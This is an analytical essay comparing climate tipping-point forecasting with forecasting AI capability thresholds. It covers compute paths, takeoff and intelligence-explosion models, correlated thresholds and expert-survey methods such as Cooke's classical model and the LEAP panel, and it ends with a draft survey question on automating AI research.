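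Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if past growth continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. They also published a web tool that turns any compute path a reader enters into a forecast.

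The projected dates are out of date because they assume that time horizons grow only about half as fast as in METR's later figures. Growth in training compute has not sped up to match, so either developers have greatly increased their spending on experiments or the proportional rule no longer holds for some other reason, such as reinforcement learning. The model also excludes a feedback in which AI researchers improve algorithms without more chips. If that feedback is strong, slower compute growth would delay AI by less than the model predicts.

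A conditional forecast could look like this, using the invented threshold of 10^30 effective FLOP and a starting point of 10^27. The standard deviation of the path is 1.5 OOM after five years and 3 OOM after ten:

| Scenario | Growth per year | Crossed within 5 years | Crossed within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment keeps growing | 1 OOM | 75% | 96% |
| Growth halves | 0.5 OOM | 43% | 70% |
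| Training runs stay at today's size, algorithms improve | 0.3 OOM | 30% | 50% |

A forecaster who gave the scenarios probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% could combine the five-year results into a single 57%. That number is useful to someone who has to prepare for any of the scenarios. A government considering a cap on training runs would learn more from the difference between 75% and 30%. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that algorithms depend on compute, and the cap also limited experiments, the 30% would be too high.

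AI scenarios are harder to keep fixed than climate scenarios. Investors put more money into compute when AI becomes more useful, so slow investment may speed up if the threshold turns out to be low. Warming can also prompt governments to cut emissions, but much more slowly. An AI scenario might therefore need to specify a rule for investment, such as a legal limit or a share of AI revenue, instead of a fixed amount of compute for each year.

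### Does AI have an overshoot?

A trained model still exists if compute later falls, so an AI forecaster should compare the threshold with the highest effective compute any developer has reached. This matches the case of instantaneous triggering, where tipping starts as soon as the threshold is crossed. The highest compute reached so far can't fall, so the simple crossing formula needs no correction for overshoot.

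Lower compute wouldn't keep other developers below the threshold for long, either. Suppose a capability takes 10^28 physical FLOP with today's methods, and an agreement limits training runs to 10^27. If algorithms keep improving by 0.3 OOM a year, developers could reach the same capability within the limit after a little over three years. The climate equivalent would be a Greenland threshold that fell every year while people were trying to lower temperatures.

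Some of the effects are easier to reverse than the capability. A company can delete a model that it has kept on its own servers, but it can't delete copies that other people hold. Running millions of copies takes many chips, so a government that shut down data centres would reduce the work AI does even if the model files survived.

Automated AI research has the closest counterpart to a safe overshoot. If AI systems began to improve one another but still needed large amounts of compute, a quick cut in compute might stop the process before it went far, just as an ice sheet can survive a brief period of warming. The time available for the cut would depend on how long each round of improvement took. If each round took a month and made research 20% faster, research would be about nine times as fast after a year.

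## When crossing one threshold changes the odds of crossing others

Suppose five tipping elements each have a 30% chance of tipping. If they are independent, the chance that at least one tips is 83% (1 − 0.7^5), and the chance that all five tip is 0.2%. If they are perfectly correlated, they all tip together or not at all, so both chances are 30%. The expected number that tip is 1.5 in both cases.

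Dependence can arise in three ways. Crossing one threshold can shift another, as when meltwater from Greenland lowers the level of warming at which the AMOC collapses. A crossing can also cause other thresholds to be reached sooner, as when thawing permafrost releases carbon that warms the whole planet. Finally, estimates for several elements can be wrong together because they share the same gaps in knowledge, even if the elements don't affect one another.

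As an example of shared ignorance, suppose the climate is equally likely to be fragile, with each element having a 50% chance of tipping, or robust, with each having a 10% chance. Each element still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one tips is now 69%. If one tips, the probability for each of the others rises to 43%, because the tipping is evidence that the climate is fragile. Preventing the first element from tipping would not have protected the others, though it would have if meltwater linked them.

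### Interactions between tipping elements

In their 2005–2006 survey, Kriegler and colleagues also asked experts whether learning that one event had been triggered would change their probability for another. A majority of the experts saw some effect in 12 of the 20 ordered pairs that five events give, and in seven of those 12 the majority judged the second event more likely if the first had been triggered.

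Experts who saw an effect gave a lower and an upper bound for this ratio:

$$m = \frac{P(B \mid A \text{ has already been triggered})}{P(B)}$$

Suppose an expert gives the AMOC a 20% chance of collapse and Greenland a 50% chance of tipping, and thinks $m$ is 1.5. The AMOC's probability is then 30% if Greenland tips first and 10% if it doesn't, which averages to 20%. The expert's 20% already includes the effect of Greenland's meltwater, so an analyst who raised it to account for the meltwater would count that effect twice.

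To keep the questions simple, the researchers asked for one range for $m$ at all levels of warming. They acknowledged that this can't be quite right. An event with a 10% probability can become ten times as likely, but one with an 80% probability can become at most 1.25 times as likely. They also wanted to know about cause and effect, not correlation. But an expert who imagined learning that Greenland had tipped might also conclude that the climate was more fragile than expected, and would find it hard to keep that out of the answer.

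In the 2025 assessment, Armstrong McKay and colleagues judged 15 of 20 interactions to be destabilising, four stabilising and one unclear. These pairs differ from the earlier 20 because the assessment covers more systems and leaves out links with very little evidence. Nine of the interactions in the assessment involve the AMOC. Greenland's meltwater weakens the AMOC, but a weaker AMOC cools the area around Greenland and may slow or even stop the melting. A weaker AMOC may also bring more rain to the southern Amazon, though probably not enough to offset the drying caused by global warming.

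Counting the interactions doesn't show how strong they are. Suppose the AMOC's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 2 to 6 °C, so its probability of collapse at 3 °C is 25%. If meltwater lowers the threshold by 0.5 °C, that probability rises to 37.5%, but a reduction of 0.1 °C raises it to only 27.5%. Armstrong McKay and colleagues conclude that the size and speed of global warming matter more than the interactions, which need time to unfold.

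### Carbon from tipped elements

Deutloff and colleagues measured one effect on the path directly. They added a simple model of carbon emissions from three tipping elements: the Amazon rainforest, abrupt permafrost thaw and permafrost collapse, in which heat from microbes in the soil keeps the thaw going. Once warming $T$ passes an element's threshold $\Theta$, its total emissions $S$ grow along an S-shaped curve:

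$$\frac{dS}{dt} = r\,\frac{T}{\Theta}\,S\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

$K$ is the most carbon the element can release, and $r$ sets the speed of release. Each simulated year, the model adds the new emissions to those from human activity and recalculates the temperature. The simulations covered the same 5,000 versions of the climate with and without this feedback, so any difference between the two sets came from the added carbon.

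| | SSP1-2.6 (low emissions) | SSP2-4.5 (close to current policies) |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt permafrost thaw triggered | 79% | 98% |
| Amazon dieback triggered | 13% | 53% |
| Permafrost collapse triggered | 5% | 37% |
| Median extra warming in 2300 | 0.08 °C | 0.22 °C |
| Rise in average triggering probability | 2 points | 3 points |

The rise from 64% to 67% is the largest in any of the five scenarios, and amounts to about half an extra tipping element out of 16. The rise is smaller with lower emissions because the Amazon and the permafrost prone to collapse usually stay intact. With higher emissions, warming passes most of the thresholds anyway, so a little more warming makes hardly any difference.

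The median extra warming from carbon released by tipping elements is at most a tenth of the median warming from human emissions in every scenario. The upper tail is more worrying, since the 95th percentile reaches 0.91 °C in 2500 under SSP2-4.5. Deutloff and colleagues think their carbon estimates are high compared with other studies, and they assume that tipping elements start releasing carbon as soon as warming passes a threshold, which probably exaggerates the feedback too. But they leave out gradual permafrost thaw, which has no threshold and could release up to 260 billion tonnes of carbon. They found no cascade in which carbon from one element tips many others. They did not model cascades through meltwater, rainfall or ocean currents, so those remain possible.

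### AI that speeds up its own path

AI can change its own path much more directly, because AI systems can do the research that makes effective compute grow. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, simulated this with his Full Takeoff Model. In his central scenario, AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them at 10^36. At each time step, the model calculates how many tasks AI can do and how much this speeds up research on algorithms and chips and adds to economic growth, which pays for larger training runs. It then uses these results to calculate effective compute for the next step.

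If AI takes over a share $f$ of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. Research then speeds up by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

which is 1.25 when $f$ is 20%, 2 when it is 50% and 4 when it is 75%. AI may also do its share much faster than people did. With Davidson's guess about how far the remaining human tasks would hold everything up, the speed-up could be as much as the cube of this factor, or eightfold when $f$ is 50%.

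In the central scenario, going from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them takes about 12 years without help from AI and about five with it. Across 10,000 simulations with varied settings, the median is about three years, and 80% of the results lie between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson started from Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement, but his median date for full automation is 2043, compared with her 2053 for transformative AI, mostly because of the feedback from AI speeding up its own development.

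If the compute needed for full automation is fixed, the feedback also means that a wider gap between 20% and full automation brings full automation sooner, because AI starts helping with research earlier.

Davidson also allowed for shared ignorance. In his simulations, a high compute requirement tends to go with a wide gap, and rapid investment in one part of AI tends to go with rapid investment in the others. He suspects he made these correlations too strong, which would make extreme results look too likely.

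### Whether progress accelerates or fades

Once AI does all the research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. But new ideas also become harder to find. The balance depends on the returns to research effort, $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If nothing else limits research, and the effort is proportional to software efficiency $S$, then

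$$\text{growth rate of } S \propto S^{\,1 - 1/r}$$

Growth accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month, the next ones go like this:

| $r$ | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 6 months |

Davidson estimated returns ($r$) of 1.25 by comparing past algorithmic progress with research spending. He called his estimate of spending growth shaky and cautiously assumed that software efficiency doubles only every 2.5 years. If it doubled every year with the same spending growth, $r$ would be about 3. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but notes that the data are limited and the models simplified.

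Adding researchers also leads to duplicated work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with an exponent $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only 25 times as fast. An $r$ estimated from the historical record already reflects this duplication, but the duplication still reduces the initial jump when a company adds millions of AI researchers.

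The model that METR published in February 2026 gives a much weaker feedback. Its main equation is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

$L$ is the number of human researchers and $C$ is the amount of compute. The automated share $f$ rises with effective compute but never reaches 100%. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ measure how much labour and compute contribute to progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

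If AI replaced all the human researchers, labour would grow in proportion to $S$, and $r$ would be $\alpha/\beta$. Near the middle of METR's ranges, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.65, so $r$ is only about 0.3. Automating research would then give a boost that faded unless the company kept adding chips. Software efficiency still grows at least a thousandfold by 2035 in most of METR's simulations, largely because compute, which the model takes as an outside input, keeps growing.

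METR chose several conservative assumptions and did not design the model to predict what happens after full automation. The contrast with Davidson's 1.25 still shows how much the result depends on labour's contribution. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, a thousandfold increase in research labour makes progress only four times as fast if compute stays fixed.

### The compute bottleneck

A shortage of chips for experiments would hold back AI researchers less if more thinking could easily make up for fewer experiments. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily thinking can replace experiments.

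Suppose labour and compute start out equally important and the number of researchers becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed. If $\sigma$ is above 1, research can speed up without limit. If it is 2/3, the value implied by Davidson's central assumption, research speeds up at most fourfold. If it is close to zero, research hardly speeds up at all.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated $\sigma$ from data on AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes. The alternative model accounts for the rising expense of experiments at the scale of the latest AI systems, and estimates $\sigma$ at about zero. The data on compute and wages are also limited, so the study can't settle the question.

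*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that past improvements in algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips. This answer is good if small experiments reliably show what will work in large models, but weaker if researchers have to test each idea near the scale of the latest model. Companies tend to use efficiency gains to train more capable models, and experiments near that scale grow with them.

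In Davidson's model, experimental compute limits AI progress, and progress still accelerates sharply in his central scenario. Astral Codex Ten changed the model's settings and found that preventing an explosion seemed to require values that don't match observations of the real economy. But it added that those observations may not be a good guide, because 100 million AI researchers would be an unusual workforce.

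### How much research AI already does

The factor $1/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the share of tasks automated, allows a rough comparison of estimates of AI's contribution. METR's educated guess, based partly on asking around, was that AI had automated 25% to 50% of research tasks by January 2026, which corresponds to a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. The fourfold speed-up reported in Anthropic's staff surveys would correspond to 75% of tasks, and the speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in METR's study of programmers would correspond to 4% to 17%.

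These figures measure how much faster people work, not how much faster AI improves. If labour has an exponent of only 0.2, the 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated for Anthropic in November would require a 14-fold increase in effective labour, or automation of about 93% of research tasks. AI may have automated that much since January, but it seems more likely that labour matters more than METR's middle settings imply or that the 1.7 estimate is too high. If labour matters more, the feedback is also stronger.

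*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September, says the productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, but newer systems were probably getting close. It also argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation of the rest advances quickly enough. There is fairly good evidence that AI's contribution to AI R&D is large and growing, but nobody has shown that the process would sustain itself with a fixed supply of chips.

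### A path that depends on the thresholds

A hypothetical developer has 10^27 effective FLOP, and its effective compute grows tenfold each year. A second capability, such as designing new medicines without human help, takes 10^34 effective FLOP. If the compute path is external, meaning that automating research doesn't change it, the developer reaches this second capability in seven years, wherever the threshold for automating research lies.

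Now suppose that growth triples once AI automates research. If automating research takes 10^30 effective FLOP, the developer achieves it after three years and reaches the second capability 16 months later, or four years and four months from the start. If it takes 10^32, the second capability arrives after five years and eight months. Uncertainty about the first threshold therefore makes the date of the second capability uncertain, even though the second threshold is the same in both cases.

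For the carbon feedback that Deutloff and colleagues studied, ignoring how crossings change the path shifts the average probability of tipping by at most three percentage points. In Davidson's central scenario, ignoring this effect more than doubles the time from 20% to full automation. AI forecasters therefore can't safely fix a path first and compare it with each threshold separately, as climate scientists often do. They need to sample all the thresholds together, move forward in small steps and recalculate the growth of effective compute after each crossing. Deutloff and colleagues did much the same when they added the carbon from tipped elements to each year's emissions.

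## Which elicitation practices carry over to AI

Kriegler's team asked experts about events that nobody had observed and that models could not predict conclusively. AI forecasters are in much the same position, so most of the team's practices carry over with small changes. AI forecasters also have the advantage of being able to check many of their experts' predictions within a year or two.

Two series of surveys show current practice in AI. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues answered. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel called LEAP about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first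 three of these surveys, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. For comparison, the panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

### Defining the event by its end state

Kriegler's team defined Greenland's melting as leaving the island largely ice-free. AI surveys need definitions at least as clear, as Grace and colleagues found when they asked nearly the same question in two ways. They asked 1,714 respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation.

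| Wording | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% dates for AI that could do every task and AI that could do every occupation are 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so the first AI should be able to do every occupation too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, who put full automation of labour 122 years away and AI that could do every task about 45 years away.

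Grace and colleagues don't know why the two versions of the question got different answers. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to think about particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some may also have estimated when companies would replace their workers, although the question asked only when this would be feasible. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

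The practice of defining a threshold by its end state carries over to AI if the definition includes a test that somebody could carry out. The Greenland and "every task" wordings both describe an end state, but a satellite can show whether Greenland has ice, while nobody could check whether AI can do every task.

Experts' forecasts also depend on whether they are asked for a probability or a date. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for probabilities at fixed years and the other half for years at fixed probabilities. The date by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 with fixed probabilities. Climate surveys that ask only for probabilities at fixed temperatures could have a similar problem. An AI survey could ask some experts for the probability that a capability is reached by 10^29 FLOP and others for the compute at which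 that probability reaches 50%.

LEAP's questions come with detailed rules for deciding the outcome. When no measurement can decide it, the panel sometimes votes. This is practical, but it led to a mistake in the first survey. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, explained why that was wrong, and the institute corrected its report.

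Suppose every panelist is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Each panelist would then assign zero probability to a majority choosing it.

### Conditioning on a stated path

Each expert in Kriegler's survey gave separate answers for three corridors of warming. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume only that science would continue without major disruption, and most LEAP questions specify a date but no path for compute. One respondent might expect a huge increase in investment and another a ban on large training runs. If these two respondents give different dates, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the capability or about the path.

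In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would speed up under several scenarios. This is closer to climate practice, but with so few people it is mainly a test of the method.

A compute scenario should also say why compute reached the stated level. If an expert hears only that the largest training run of 2029 used 10^30 FLOP, she may infer that earlier AI was profitable enough to pay for it, and raise her probability for that reason. Saying that chip supply limited compute to that level would largely remove this clue. Single levels of compute would also be better than broad corridors, because a wide range in an expert's answer could simply reflect the width of the corridor.

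### Lower and upper probabilities

LEAP panelists usually give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for a quantity. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs from each respondent, each a year and a probability, and fitted a curve to them. Both methods show how unsure someone is about the outcome, but not how good they think the evidence is. A forecaster who says 50% after weighing strong evidence on both sides gives the same answer as one who has no idea.

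Lower and upper probabilities would distinguish these two forecasters, and they seem especially suited to distant capabilities, where the evidence is thin. They work less well for near-term questions, because LEAP rewards accuracy with scoring rules that need a single probability, and an expert who answered "between 0 and 1" could never be wrong. Surveys could therefore ask for a single probability on questions that will be resolved soon and a range on the rest.

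### Letting experts decline

In Kriegler's survey, experts refused to give a probability in 21% of responses. Refusals are much rarer in AI. Grace's *FAQ* on the methods of the AI Impacts surveys reports that in 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The lowest figure was 90%, for a question about when AI could replace AI researchers, the threshold that many forecasts depend on.

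Those figures may mean that AI researchers feel able to answer, or that they guess when they are expected to answer. LEAP pays experts about $167 for each survey they complete, which gives them a reason to answer every question.

Letting experts decline to answer carries over easily, provided that surveys record their reasons. If an expert declines because she thinks nobody can know the probability, an analyst can represent her answer as a range of 0 to 1. Suppose eight experts give ranges that average 0.2 to 0.5, and two decline for this reason. Including those two widens the pooled range to 0.16–0.60. An expert who declines because the event would be harmless has said nothing about its probability, so the analyst should leave her out.

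### Asking first whether a threshold exists

LEAP has already adopted a similar practice. In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, panelists gave the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100, and then gave a date assuming it would. AGI was defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. More than half the panel would have to agree that such a system existed.

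According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100. If it arrives, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Combining these medians gives rough overall probabilities of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in about 2057. Quoting 2050 as the date by which experts consider AGI more likely than not would therefore be about seven years too early.

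AGI could arrive in 2120, so asking whether it will arrive by 2100 doesn't test whether a threshold exists. A survey about compute would need to ask whether any amount would be enough for AGI with methods that build on today's. Cotra answered a similar question when she gave 10% to "none of these."

### Core experts, weights and individual answers

Core experts are harder to identify in AI. A glaciologist who studies Greenland is clearly an expert on whether its ice will collapse, but someone who trains language models may know little about forecasting or how companies use AI. Among LEAP's experts, the differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. It still makes sense to ask people to rate their expertise and to show the groups separately, but there is less reason to include only the core experts.

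Testing different weights for experts' answers carries over unchanged. Murphy and colleagues reweighted their respondents to match the people they had invited. For example, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. The reweighting hardly changed the results.

Kriegler's test is harsher than reweighting by age or employer because it can give more weight to whichever experts gave the lowest or highest answers. LEAP's experts estimated the probability that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Their median answer was 60%, but a quarter said less than 30% and another quarter said more than 81%. If each weight can vary by 100%, the lower bound is the average of the lower half of the answers, which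 must be below 45%, and the upper bound is the average of the upper half, which must be above 70%. Reweighting by age or employer could easily miss a disagreement this large.

Individual answers matter because an average can represent a view that nobody holds. Suppose half the experts are sure that a capability will arrive in 2030 and the other half are sure it will arrive in 2080. The average curve jumps to 50% in 2030 and stays there until 2080. In LEAP, disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. Kriegler's team published each expert's answers under a number instead of a name. AI surveys could do the same, but they would have to describe employers broadly, since an answer from "a senior researcher at a leading lab" might be easy to trace.

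### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the "classical model", which bases experts' weights on evidence. Experts first answer calibration questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If her percentiles are accurate, about 5% of the true values will fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between her 5th and 50th, 45% between her 50th and 95th, and 5% above her 95th.

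The organisers measure how far her results depart from these shares with

$$2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

$N$ is the number of questions, $s_i$ is the share of true values that fell in band $i$, and $p_i$ is the share that should have. They then compare the result with a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) to get a P-value, which is roughly the chance that an expert with accurate percentiles would do at least this badly. Here are three hypothetical experts who each answered 16 questions:

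| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.036 |
| Clara | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.000009 |

Ben and Clara were overconfident because too many true values fell outside their ranges. An expert could avoid this by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model multiplies each expert's P-value by an information score that is higher for narrower ranges. Suppose these scores are 1.0 for Anna, 1.5 for Ben and 2.0 for Clara, and that anyone with a P-value below 0.01 gets no weight. Anna then gets about 95% of the weight, Ben about 5%, and Clara none, although her ranges were the narrowest.

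*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) used this method with 22 specialists at meetings in Washington and near London. The experts answered 16 calibration questions, then estimated ice loss if the world warmed by 2 °C or 5 °C. Only eight had P-values above 0.01, and two of those eight received 58% of the weight. For 5 °C, the combined estimate was that melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 51 cm by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. For 2 °C, the figures were 26 cm and 81 cm.

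Among the eight experts who passed, the exact weights made little difference. For 5 °C of warming, before adding the ice sheets' existing rate of loss, the median was 46 cm with equal weights and 43 cm with performance weights. Leaving out the other experts mattered more. According to Bamber and colleagues, weighting all the experts equally would have made the 90% ranges very roughly twice as wide as those from the best-scoring combination, which used only two experts.

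They also asked the experts how losses from different ice sheets depend on one another. With 5 °C of warming, accounting for this dependence raised the 95th percentile for 2300 from 8.2 to 9.7 metres. AI surveys could usefully ask how capability thresholds depend on one another, since Davidson had to guess the correlations in his model.

### How well AI forecasters have done

Kriegler and colleagues considered it impractical to score their experts' past performance. AI forecasters are easier to score because AI passes many lesser thresholds every year. For example, 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, predicted around the start of 2025 how AI would develop by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

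| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

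The forecasters did fairly well on benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. Some also gave 80% intervals. Across these six measures and a question about public concern, about 77% of the intervals contained the true value, close to the ideal 80%. For revenue, only 58% did.

Participants in the 2022 tournament that lowered Cotra's estimate did worse on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers, out of 172 that 169 people worked on. On average, experts gave a 24.6% probability to what happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. Over all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The group's median forecast was much better than the typical individual's, but neither individual forecasters nor the median beat a formula that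 extended existing trends.

LEAP's experts have also been too cautious at times. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, by solving 5 of 15 problems. A reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than it looked.

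### Does skill on near questions predict skill on distant ones?

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Weighting participants by their accuracy would therefore not have favoured either the worried or the unworried.

The 2025 survey gave a similar result. Participants who expected machines that could do every task to arrive after 2030 forecast scores on benchmarks related to AI research slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI suggests this is because two people can agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise and still disagree about what the scores mean. Someone may expect AGI to take decades because she thinks benchmarks leave out most of what a human worker does, and accurate forecasts of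 next year's scores do little to show whether she is right.

Cooke's method has the same weakness in climate science. Researchers have tested it by calculating experts' weights from some calibration questions and checking them on others, and weighting experts by their performance usually does better than weighting them equally. But these tests only cover questions with known answers, so they don't show whether the weights improve long-range forecasts such as sea level in 2300.

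The P-value also poses a statistical problem for AI forecasting because it treats the calibration questions as independent, but one new method can improve AI on many benchmarks at once. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, the best reported score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 24%, and the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 55% to about 72%. A forecaster who happened to expect reasoning models could look skilled on 16 questions because of one good guess.

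Performance weights are probably worth using for forecasts a year or two ahead. For distant thresholds, they would be more convincing if the calibration questions covered steps towards the threshold, such as the share of research tasks that AI does without correction, or how much longer a project takes without AI. LEAP includes both near and distant questions, so it should eventually show whether the same people forecast both well.

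### Less evidence, more private information

A good questionnaire can't make up for missing evidence. Experts on the Greenland ice sheet can draw on the physics of melting and on evidence from past climates. AI researchers have only loose comparisons with the brain, and scaling laws that forecast how well a model will predict text but not when it could run a research project.

Surveying more people doesn't solve this. Grace and colleagues had almost four times as many respondents in 2023 as in the previous survey, which made their estimate of the average view more precise, but they noted that the respondents' predictions had not converged. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers can measure opinion in their field much better than a survey of 13 Greenland specialists can measure opinion among glaciologists, and still be less informative about the threshold.

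Many AI experts work for the companies whose progress they are predicting. Employees may own shares that rise in value when people expect rapid progress, or they may want to believe that their safety work is sufficient. Climate scientists have interests too, such as reputations and research funding, but they don't usually own assets whose value depends on forecasts of ice sheet loss.

LEAP offers little evidence of bias from this source. About 18% of the experts it invited worked at leading AI labs, compared with 8% of those who responded, and giving the lab employees more weight hardly changed the results. But the employees who responded may differ from those who didn't. Company leaders have publicly predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which implies much faster progress than the panel forecast. Those leaders may be biased, or they may have seen something the panel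 hadn't.

Employees of AI companies can test models months before release and see results their company never publishes. This private evidence makes their forecasts more useful, but outsiders can't check it. Climate experts mostly work from published data and models, so a critic can examine the reasons for an unusual answer.

Private information would also distort performance weights. An employee who has tested a model due next spring should do well on questions about next spring. Cooke's model would then give her more weight for distant forecasts too, although her advantage may last only a few months. She may also have the largest financial interest in the answer. Asking respondents about their employer, their shares and their use of unpublished information would not remove this bias, but it would let analysts compare the results with and without insiders.

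### How quickly answers go out of date

Kriegler's team finished its survey in April 2006 and published the results in March 2009. The world probably warmed by less than 0.1 °C in that time. At current growth rates, the compute used to train leading language models would increase about 125-fold over three years, and methods would improve as well.

Beliefs about AI can also change suddenly. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2061. That date moved only one year earlier in the 2022 survey, to 2060, but a year later it had moved another 13 years, to 2047. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were still "coming soon".

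LEAP's monthly surveys are a better model. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, up from a previous best of about 1.5 hours.

Frequent surveys leave less time for the careful follow-up that Kriegler's team did by email. A reasonable compromise would be to take time to agree on definitions, keep them fixed, and ask the same people again every few months. LEAP has begun to do this. After nine months, it asked panelists again to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and most of those who answered both times stayed within a point of their earlier rating.

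### A draft question

A question about automating AI research that follows these practices might read like this:

> A developer has automated AI research if its AI systems can work for six months without help from human researchers and improve its training methods at least as much as its staff and AI systems together did in the previous six months. The computing budget must be the same in both periods, and outside auditors must confirm the result.
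>
> 1. Could AI ever meet this definition, given unlimited compute and training methods that build on those of 2026? Give a lower and an upper probability, or decline and explain why.
> 2. Assume that it could. Suppose chip supply limits the largest training run by the end of 2029 to 10^28 physical FLOP, and limits compute for experiments in the same proportion. Give a lower and an upper probability that some developer's AI could meet the definition by then. Repeat this for limits of 10^29 and 10^30 FLOP.
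> 3. Rate your expertise on this question from 1 to 4. State what kind of organisation you work for, whether you own shares in an AI company and whether you used unpublished information.
> 4. For each of the 16 measures of AI's contribution to research listed below, give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for its value in 12 months.

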